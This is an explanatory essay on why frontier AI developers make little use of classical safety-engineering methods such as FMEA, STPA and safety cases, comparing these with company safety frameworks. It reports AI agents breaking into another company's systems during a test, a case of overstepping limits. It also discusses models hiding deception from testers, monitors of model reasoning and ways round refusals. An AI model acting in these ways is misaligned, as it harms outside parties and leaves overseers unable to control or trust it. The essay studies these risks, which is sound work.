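# Why frontier AI developers have made little use of classical safety-engineering methods

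## What safety engineers do, and what frontier AI developers do

Safety engineering, also called system safety, is the discipline of finding how a system could cause harm, then designing, checking and documenting controls against it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates the discipline to the years around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many of their losses came from avoidable design flaws. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and medical device manufacturers now do this work routinely.

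Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They too must decide whether a powerful system is safe enough to put into use. They rely mainly on tests of what a model can do, deliberate attacks against its safeguards, and safety policies they write and publish themselves.

### Basic terms

Safety engineers start from losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in a system refuse to accept, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of private data. Leveson and Thomas (2018), who wrote a widely used handbook of hazard analysis, define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because engineers can't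 control the wind. Other writers use the word more loosely, for any potential source of harm.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Since no useful machine has zero risk, engineers need a rule for when to stop reducing it. Under the British rule, "as low as reasonably practicable", the operator keeps adding protection until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A railway that already meets its injury target must still fit a cheap extra door sensor that would prevent more injuries.

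Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. A system needs more assurance when the stakes are higher, and engineers grade this need with integrity levels, which run from SIL 1 to SIL 4 in general industry and from ASIL A to ASIL D in cars. Software that opens train doors would get a higher level than software that announces the next stop. Higher levels have stricter requirements for design and testing, and often require the people who check the work to be more independent.

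A safety claim also applies only within a system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. For a self-driving car, these might be dry motorways in daylight. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long experience with critical software, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, never of a component alone. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

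### Looking for parts that fail

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) goes back to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems, according to Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012). NASA used it on Apollo, and carmakers and offshore oil companies had adopted it by the 1970s.

Engineers doing an FMEA divide the system into parts. For each part, they write down its purpose, how it could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. A 10 for detection means the failure would almost certainly go unnoticed. Rismani and colleagues print the detection scale in reverse, but then a higher risk priority number would not mean a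 higher risk.

For example, a sensor on a train door could report a clear doorway while somebody is standing there. With scores made up for illustration, this failure gets 8 for severity because the doors would close on that person. It gets 4 for occurrence because the likely cause, dirt on the lens, happens now and then. It gets 7 for detection because staff inspect the lens once a month, so a fault could go unseen for weeks. The risk priority number is 8 × 4 × 7 = 224. A jammed door motor, which annoys passengers but is noticed at once by the driver, might score 3 × 5 × 1 = 15, so the team deals with the sensor first. If they add an automatic self-test before every departure, the detection score falls to 2 and the risk priority number to 64.

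FMEA ranks failures crudely, by multiplying their scores on three scales. A failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other scales gets 40, while one that scores 4 on all three gets 64. A team that follows the ranking blindly will therefore work on the less severe failure first. FMEA also considers failures one at a time.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event down through AND and OR branches to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. In an early Bell example, a hot-water tank ruptures only if its relief valve fails to lift and something in the heating control also fails.

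### STPA, worked through on a train door

Engineers use FMEA and fault trees to look for things that break. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for accidents in which nothing breaks. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, human or automatic, sends commands to a process and gets signals back, and the analyst looks for ways that loop could produce a dangerous state. The method has four steps, which Thomas illustrates with a small example, an automatic controller for train doors.

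In step one, the analysts name the losses and hazards. The losses here are injuries to people who fall out, are struck by a door, or stay trapped in an emergency. Three hazards lead to these losses: the doors close on a person (crushing), the doors open while the train is moving or is not lined up with a platform (falling), and passengers and staff cannot get out in an emergency (trapping).

The second step is to draw the control structure. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation that uses the same example, shows the full control loop. The controller can command the doors to open, stop opening, close or stop closing. Sensors report the position of the doors and any obstruction in the doorway. Signals from elsewhere on the train indicate whether it is moving, whether it is lined up with a platform and whether there is an emergency. The controller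 uses these inputs to keep a running record of the situation, which STPA calls the process model. Every entry in that record can also be "unknown", so the designers have to decide what the doors should do when the controller has no reliable information.

In step three, the analysts ask, for each command, when it would be unsafe to do any of four things: withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or let it run too short or too long. The results for the two main commands look roughly like this.

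| | "Open" | "Close" |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | During an evacuation (trapping); while the doors hold a person (crushing) | Before the train moves off (falling) |
| Given | While the train is moving or away from a platform (falling) | With a person in the doorway (crushing); during an evacuation (trapping) |
| Badly timed | Late in an emergency (trapping) | Before boarding has finished (crushing); after the train has started (falling) |
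| Cut short | Partway through an emergency opening (trapping) | Before the doors have fully shut (falling) |

Engineers turn each entry into a requirement that rules it out. For example, "Open, given while the train is moving" becomes "the controller must not give the open command while the train is moving".

Even this toy system has many cases. Four yes-or-no facts (moving, at a platform, emergency, person in the doorway) make 16 contexts. With four commands, each given or withheld, that is 128 combinations before anyone considers timing. Thomas shows how a program can generate the full list, so that engineers only need to strike out the harmless entries, and how to state what remains as logic. Write G(a, c) if giving command a in context c leads to a hazard, W(a, c) if withholding it does, and R(a, c) if the controller must give it. Then, for every command and context:

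G(a, c) ⇒ not R(a, c)

W(a, c) ⇒ R(a, c)

Where G and W are both true, no rule for the controller can be safe, so the design has to change. For example, if there is a fire on a moving train, people may fall out if the doors open, but they are trapped with the fire if the doors stay shut. Thomas suggests letting passengers walk through to the next car, a solution that doesn't involve the door controller. A way through is easier and cheaper to add while the train is being designed than after it is built.

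Step four looks for loss scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe command might occur or why the equipment might not carry out a safe one. For example, the controller might close the doors on a passenger because its record shows a clear doorway. The sensor may have broken, its signal may have arrived late, or the designers may never have included a doorway sensor. If the doors close on a timer instead, a slow passenger with a pushchair may still be in the doorway when the time runs out. The controller then sends "close" and the motor shuts the doors on the passenger, even though every part has met its specification. An FMEA of the parts could easily miss this accident, since the design has no doorway sensor to fail.

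Leveson and Thomas describe one such accident, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines when it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

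Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, while taking less time and money. This claim deserves some caution, because they are promoting their own method and the handbook's only evidence is a reference to presentations at the MIT workshops on STPA. STPA also has the drawback that it doesn't estimate likelihoods, so it gives no number for ranking scenarios. But accidents without failures occur whether or not STPA outperforms the older methods.

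### The safety case, and the process around it

These analyses leave engineers with a great many tables. A safety case turns them into an argument that an outsider can contest. It has three kinds of content: a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the train doors, one small branch might read:

- Claim: on this line, the doors will not injure a passenger by closing.
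- Argument: the controller closes them only if two independent sensors show a clear doorway, and the doors reopen when they meet resistance, so an injury would take several faults at once.
- Evidence: force measurements from test closures, and the FMEA of both sensors.

A reviewer can challenge the middle line by asking whether the sensors are independent or whether frost could disable both. Thomas recalls that engineers on the space shuttle Challenger treated a primary and a backup seal as independent, and that cold weather contributed to the failure of both in 1986.

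A safety case covers a given use in a given setting, so it goes out of date when either changes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in established industries begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. If the railway moves its trains to a line with curved platforms, or a passenger gets hurt, someone has to re-examine the argument.

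Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the safety case fits into the development of a system such as an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers describe the environment, write down what the system must do in it, and analyse the hazards. They derive safety requirements from the hazards and check that these requirements cover every hazard. They specify how the system will work only after this check, then build it and verify it against the specification, mostly by code review, analysis and testing, with very little formal verification (mathematical proof). The safety case has to show that all of this was enough. Engineers also return to the hazard analysis when the design changes. If they add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, for example, they have to consider what happens when it fails.

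By their account, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check the product against its specification. The accidents came from requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their example is MCAS, the flight-control software behind two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The software's makers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. If they are right, a developer who tests a product thoroughly but skips the earlier steps leaves out the part of the process where the errors behind aviation accidents still occur.

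### How a frontier developer releases a model

A frontier AI developer usually starts by training a large neural network on text and other data. It then refines the network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries tasks and an automatic process strengthens whatever scored well. Staff then run capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause serious harm, for instance by writing cyberattacks or assisting with a biological weapon.

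The next step depends on the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around a table. One row covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. It lists the company's planned protections, including automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users only, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. The policy also requires periodic Risk Reports, in which the company weighs capabilities, threats and safeguards together and judges the overall level of risk.

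OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) follows one model, Astra, through the sequence. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

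OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to the finding. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When tested on OpenAI's set of known tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Teams inside and outside the company also red-teamed the safeguards, which means they attacked them to find weaknesses. OpenAI planned to publish the detailed results at launch in a system card, a public document that reports a model's tests and known risks. It also planned a staged release that would give a small group of testers the advanced cybersecurity functions first.

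Some of this now happens before a model is finished. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed at OpenAI: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release, stricter isolation of training environments from the internet, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools for models at or above Sol's level. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the training it covers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes furthest. It calls for structured safety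 documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

### Where the requirements come from

Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2025 that the frameworks they had examined contained only weak forms of assurance, such as red-teaming, and that developers reduced risk by adjusting the model itself, without independent protection around it. The second complaint is now dated, because a monitor that halts Astra's work is close to what they call a guard, a separate and simpler device that keeps a system inside safe limits.

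The order of work still differs. Safety engineers derive requirements from hazards, design the system to satisfy them, and then test whether it does. For example, they require that train doors stay shut in motion before anyone has chosen a motor. Frontier developers name dangerous capabilities in their frameworks, which gives them something like a hazard list, but they mostly use it to derive safeguards to put around a model, not requirements for how to build it. Which safeguards apply depends on the evaluation results. Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will then be needed.

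Feakins and colleagues compare AI development with that of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Manufacturers test for bird strikes before release, but as one step among many. Frontier AI developers often use testing to find out what they have built. During OpenAI's new exploit-writing test, which was built from flaws already on record, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

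## How far the two fields have met: publications, staff and company documents

A developer has taken up a safety-engineering method when it uses that method in its own decisions. For example, a team would have taken up STPA if it ran one on a planned training environment, found an unsafe command and redesigned the environment as a result. An outside researcher's paper on how the team could have done this would not count as uptake, nor would a policy that uses words like "hazard" and "assurance" without a supporting analysis.

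Outsiders seldom see AI developers' decisions about safety methods. They can see who publishes what, where some of the staff have worked, and what the companies write in their safety policies. This evidence is indirect and can mislead, since a company may use a method without telling anyone, or promise to use one and never do so.

### Two starting points in 2016

In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI and IBM tried to define safety for machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules. Some borrowed much more from classical safety engineering than others.

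*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the word "accident" for cases where a system built for a particular task does something harmful that its designers didn't expect. The paper sorts accidents by where the machine learning went wrong. The designers may have given the system the wrong objective, the right objective may be impractical to check often, or the system may have learned from too little or poorly chosen data.

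Amodei and colleagues use an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their running example. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. An STPA analyst would recognise this as a control loop whose feedback no longer reflects the state of the floor. The researchers looked for solutions mainly within machine learning, for example rewards that penalise the robot for changing its surroundings too much. They also borrowed a few ideas from engineering, such as "contracts" that state the conditions under which a piece of software will work.

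Amodei and colleagues also knew that another community worked on the safety of machines. In a brief review of related efforts, they praised researchers who had formally verified the US collision avoidance system for aircraft, but noted that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. The review does not mention hazard analysis. Methods such as FMEA and STPA need no mathematical proof, so this obstacle would not have ruled them out.

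The omission matters because many people started from the original paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which checks three of the original problems against real cases, describes the original list as a commonly cited taxonomy. Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote the original, later co-founded Anthropic.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), by Varshney at IBM, defines safety in a way meant to apply to any branch of engineering, as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. "Risk" covers harms whose probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" covers those whose probabilities are unknown, often because the situation is rare or new.

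Machine learning normally deals only with risk. Engineers would like to find the model h with the lowest expected error,

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)],

where X is the input, Y is the right answer and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Since they don't know the true probabilities, they minimise the average penalty over their training examples instead. Varshney lists several ways in which a model with a good average can still be dangerous. The examples may come from a different population than the people the model will serve. Rare cases may be missing from them altogether. And a patient gets one diagnosis, so a low error rate over millions of patients is little comfort if that one is wrong.

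Varshney then matched four strategies from safety engineering to machine learning:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard, as when an airship's makers fill it with something other than hydrogen. The counterpart is a model that people can interpret, so that they can find and remove quirks it has picked up from its data.
- Safety reserves are margins, such as building a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The counterpart is to choose a model for its performance under the worst plausible conditions.
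- A system that fails safely, like a train with a dead man's switch, does no harm when it stops working. A model can do this by declining to give an answer and passing the case to a human.
- Procedural safeguards include audits, training and warnings. Varshney's examples for machine learning are software that guides its users away from mistakes, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect.

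Safety reserves can be expressed mathematically. Let R(h, θ) be the error of model h under unknown conditions θ, and R*(θ) the lowest error that any model could achieve under them. The engineer picks the model that keeps the largest value of R(h, θ) / R*(θ) as small as possible. In a made-up example, 90% of a hospital group's training cases come from cities and 10% from the countryside. Model A is wrong on 2% of city cases and 20% of rural ones, while model B is wrong on 4% and 6%. Model A has the better average, 3.8% against 4.2%. But if the lowest achievable error rates are 2% for city cases and 5% for rural ones, model A's rural error rate is four times the minimum. Model B's error rate is at most twice the minimum in either setting, so an engineer who wants a safety reserve chooses model B.

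Varshney applied all this to decisions such as medical diagnoses, loans and prison sentences, and excluded low-stakes uses such as choosing a news story for a web page. Varshney's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (October 2016) applied the same four strategies to machines that act in the physical world, decision-making and data products. A present-day chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either the high-stakes or the low-stakes group, because the same model may suggest a recipe to one user and interpret a medical scan for another.

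### Workshops, audits and safety cases

From 2018, people from the two fields could meet at the WAISE workshop on "AI safety engineering", held alongside SAFECOMP, a European conference on safety-critical computing. The SafeAI workshop followed in 2019 at the conference of AAAI, a large association of AI researchers. These workshops show that some people from the two fields were talking to each other, but they are little evidence of whether anyone worked differently afterwards.

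*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) was a more practical attempt, and eight of its nine authors worked at Google. It proposed an internal audit that a company's own staff would carry out before launching an AI product. The auditборrowed checklists, FMEA and traceability (linking each part of a design to the requirement behind it) from aerospace. It also used the design history file from medical devices, a record of every stage of development that includes a hazard analysis and that the manufacturer must keep up to date. US law requires device makers to follow documented design controls. No comparable rule bound the AI teams the audit was designed for, so it measured products against the company's own published AI principles.

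They illustrated the audit with two invented clients. One wants a tool that screens families for child abuse. The tool's FMEA starts from two failures. A false alarm may split up a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The other client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The stakes are much lower, but the booth may still not work for autistic customers or people from cultures with different smiling habits. The auditors rank such failures early and use the ranking to decide what to test.

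Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of large AI products. They also warned that an audit has to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike most AI development. The paper shows that people at Google understood FMEA and could adapt it, but because both clients are imaginary, it doesn't show that any team had to use it.

In 2024 attention moved to safety cases. Clymer and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues, and Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, all proposed that AI developers write them. Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that this template and a later sketch by Korbak and colleagues both use a notation called Claims,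 Arguments, Evidence. Mylius traces the notation to a 2014 paper that Robin Bloomfield co-wrote. This is the most direct transfer between the fields so far, because people who write about frontier AI are using a working format developed for older kinds of critical system. Google's policy now also requires a safety case for its most dangerous models.

### Recent papers come mostly from outside the companies

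Hazard analysis has spread less far. Several researchers had recommended STPA for AI by 2023, and in 2025 Mylius tried it on a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. Mylius did this work on a fellowship at GovAI, an independent research centre, and John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, was one of the reviewers. The work connected the two fields, but no developer took part. Mylius lists a trial on a real system, with information from the people who built it, as future work.

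Other system-safety writers have criticised how AI researchers approach safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments. It acknowledges that the review mentions system safety as a way of covering both engineering and organisations, but draws on Leveson's work to argue that the review's own idea of safety is too narrowly technical. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related criticism of "responsible AI", the work on fairness and social harm, arguing that engineers mostly check components instead of whole systems. The AUC in its title is a common accuracy score.

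Some safety engineers are also adopting AI, which is different from AI developers adopting safety engineering. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to help safety engineers with STPA, and then applies STPA to the tool itself.

No study appears to have measured how often AI safety researchers cite safety engineers or write papers with them. The closest studies concern a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses 6,442 papers to map co-authorship, but it excludes everyone with only one paper, which removes more than three quarters of the authors. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that 95.4% of papers do not engage with the other side's concerns. Safety engineers may get even less attention from either group, since these two groups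 both study AI and still take little notice of each other. That is a guess, but it could be tested with the same methods.

Maps that cover only AI safety research don't help much in judging how far the two fields have met. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* follows citations within work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. *What holds AI safety together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, maps the co-authors of 200 papers. A commenter objected that this was a narrow base and suggested adding citations.

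*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives a more hopeful picture, treating AI safety as a natural extension of older technological safety. It maps the terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed AI safety papers and finds four clusters. One, on controlling agents under constraints, resembles control theory, and another includes safety assurance. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise accepts that many technical parts of the field count as examples of safety engineering. But researchers in two fields can work on similar problems, and even use the same words, without reading each other's work. Mylius warns that "control" in AI safety often means safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to deceive its developers, while in STPA it covers any command that steers a process.

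### Who works on safety at the developers

There is even less evidence about staff. At least one safety engineer, Heidy Khlaaf, has done hazard analysis for a frontier developer. She was first author on OpenAI's 2022 analysis of Codex, its code-writing model. At Google, Andrew Smart worked on both the 2020 audit and the 2022 study of FMEA and STPA by Rismani and colleagues. Several staff members at the UK AI Security Institute have written about safety cases, which shows interest in the method but doesn't show how many of them trained as safety engineers.

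The study by Rismani and colleagues comes closest to a sample of staff. In the summer of 2022 they interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. None had expertise in safety or reliability engineering, so the interviewers spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. But Rismani and colleagues found their interviewees through their own contacts and through recommendations, and didn't name the companies. Because the interviewees worked on ethical risks, the study might well have missed any safety engineers in other departments.

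In its policy, Anthropic says it wants the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have significant expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and especially in how such evaluations can mislead. It doesn't ask for experience with hazard analysis or safety cases. This is weak evidence of which skills the companies look for, because a reviewer with that experience could still qualify, and a company may hire for skills that it doesn't request from reviewers.

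Job advertisements would be better evidence, because they show what a company is willing to pay for. They would have to be counted systematically across companies and years, since a single advertisement for a "safety engineer" could be for someone who trains models to refuse harmful requests. Without such a count, or a list of who works in these teams, nobody can say whether the developers employ few safety engineers or just don't publicise them. Any explanation that depends on a shortage of safety engineers therefore has very little evidence.

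### What the companies' policies require

Company policies are more informative, because developers use them to state what they have undertaken to do. The comparison below covers three documents: version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models; OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026); and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). OpenAI wrote its document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach.

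| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic hazard identification | Risk Reports must give the criteria for choosing which threats to assess; no named method | Uses internal lists of risks, staff expertise and outside research; no named method | Mentions "structured processes"; no named method |
| Safety requirements derived from hazards | Sets goals for safeguards at each capability threshold and suggests likely measures | Recommends a level of security for each critical capability; staff may choose other safeguards once a model gets there | Staff fit safeguards to the model's capabilities and the planned release |
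| Graded rigour | Asks for stronger protection as capabilities grow, and for stricter evidence once AI can automate research | Requires a safety case for severe risks and a simpler assessment for lesser ones | Sorts most risks into three tiers of capability, with no matching levels of rigour |
| Safety case or similar argument | Recommends a "strong argument" to the whole industry; commits itself to Risk Reports | Requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical level | Requires a written justification, including conditions that could undermine it |
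| Independent assessment | Must obtain an outside review in some cases | May involve outsiders; an internal body decides | May ask outside experts |
| Upkeep after release | Publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | May revise safety cases after incidents or monitoring | Considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models |

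The policies come closest to safety engineering in requiring an argument that the risks are acceptable and in keeping that argument up to date. OpenAI's justification must include the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A railway's safety case similarly depends on conditions such as the shape of its platforms. Google defines a safety case as an "assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For dangers such as cyberattacks, Google requires a safety case before it releases a model outside the company. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, it also requires one before high-risk internal uses.

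Google also sets its critical levels by working backwards, as safety engineers do with a fault tree. Its staff start with a severe harm, trace the main foreseeable paths to it, and identify the minimum capabilities a model would need. Google uses the result as a threshold for testing models rather than to change their design.

On graded rigour, Google's distinction between severe and lesser risks comes closest to an integrity level. OpenAI's tiers describe how dangerous a model is, but not how strong the evidence for its safeguards must then be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 document, criticised its sections on safeguards for leaving out the level of assurance. Still, OpenAI has shown some caution by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

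Anthropic has the most detailed rules on independent assessment, but they leave the company much discretion. It must get an outside review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that passes its threshold for automating AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand a review at other times. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Still, the chief executive and another senior official decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they can do so before the reviewers have finished. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before that decision.

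Anthropic's new policy requires more regular reporting than the old one, and makes the company's duty to argue that a model is safe depend on what competitors do. Under the old policy, once a model passed a certain threshold for automating research, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy made a "strong argument" a recommendation for the whole industry, because Anthropic did not want to bind itself alone. The company will still require one of itself, and delay its work if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close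 behind.

All three companies borrow heavily from information security, the profession that protects computers and data, so none of this comes from a general dislike of other people's engineering standards. OpenAI holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a security management standard, and undergoes outside audits of its security controls. Google grades the protection of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic uses the same scale in its recommendations. Graded levels and outside auditors are therefore already normal at these companies for preventing model theft, but OpenAI and Google leave outside assessment optional when judging whether a model is safe to use.

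### Whether any developer describes a hazard analysis

Mylius read the 2024 and 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found no detailed description of a structured way to identify and analyse hazards. The companies mentioned workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting. Mylius recommended that any company with a structured method publish it, and that the others assign one or two people to try STPA on a single threat.

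The finding still holds for the three policies from 2026. Google now sets out a sequence from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept them, but for the first step it lists sources of information and gives no procedure for finding risks. OpenAI's wording has improved with the phrase "structured processes", but the phrase is also followed by a list of sources, such as internal research, academics and government agencies.

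The practical difference is how easily a reviewer can see what the search has missed. In an STPA of train doors, analysts ask four questions about every command, so a reviewer can spot one that nobody answered. A list of dangers doesn't show what was left out. Google and OpenAI, for example, both include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among their main risks, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for either. Anthropic may have good reasons, and its Risk Reports must explain how it chooses threats, but a reader of the table can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Mylius goes further and calls high assurance impossible without a systematic method. That is a little too strong if it suggests that a systematic search is always complete. STPA analysts can also leave a controller out of their diagram, although others can check the diagram for such gaps.

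This evidence covers only what the companies publish, and some may do more in private. But ignorance of the methods can't be the whole explanation, especially at Google. Its researchers adapted FMEA for AI audits in 2020, and by 2021 the company had tried STPA on its own online services, yet its framework for frontier models mentions neither method.

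## The view that general-purpose models have no specification to assure against

Frontier developers may make little use of the classical methods because the methods don't fit what they build. An engineer who works on train doors knows what the doors are for, where the train will run, how a sensor can fail and roughly how often it does. The developers of a general-purpose language model know much less about what it will be used for, where it will be used, how it can fail and how often it will.

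### What developers don't know about their models

Train doors have one function, whereas a language model may draft a letter, explain a blood test and edit a payment system's code within the same hour, and its makers sell it for that range. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) calls the risks of such models "intractable" to evaluate while their operating conditions remain undefined, because there are too many applications and each has its own risks. Khlaaf, who worked on the Codex hazard analysis and has audited safety-critical software, does not oppose safety engineering.

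Failures are also harder to list. Hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of design mistakes, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Makers of ordinary critical software therefore trust careful design to produce good behaviour. As Khlaaf points out, the designers of a machine-learning model decide how it learns but not what it learns. They can follow every rule for writing good code and still not know how the trained model will behave.

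Developers also find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer calls predicting abilities in advance "borderline impossible" in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for MIRI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. AI companies have benchmarks instead of the decades of failure records that oil companies can draw on. Risk assessors normally start with some idea of a system's abilities and failure modes. Khlaaf accepts in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a 2023 submission to the US government, that for language models they need to test capabilities first, which partly justifies the order in which frontier developers work.

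Finally, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. The engineer's essay for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, like a flat spare in the boot. Researchers sometimes test a model by tempting it to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may become honest, or it may get better at hiding its deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

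### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to a fraction p of the prompts it receives. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts produce no such answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The final column below assumes that a person checks one answer a minute and works 2,000 hours a year.

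| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time to check the answers by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 25 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 years |

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

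Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is only one half.

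Large numbers of users make such strict targets reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a rate of one critical failure per billion hours leaves a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A model that answered a billion prompts a day, with one seriously harmful answer per billion, would produce one such answer a day on average.

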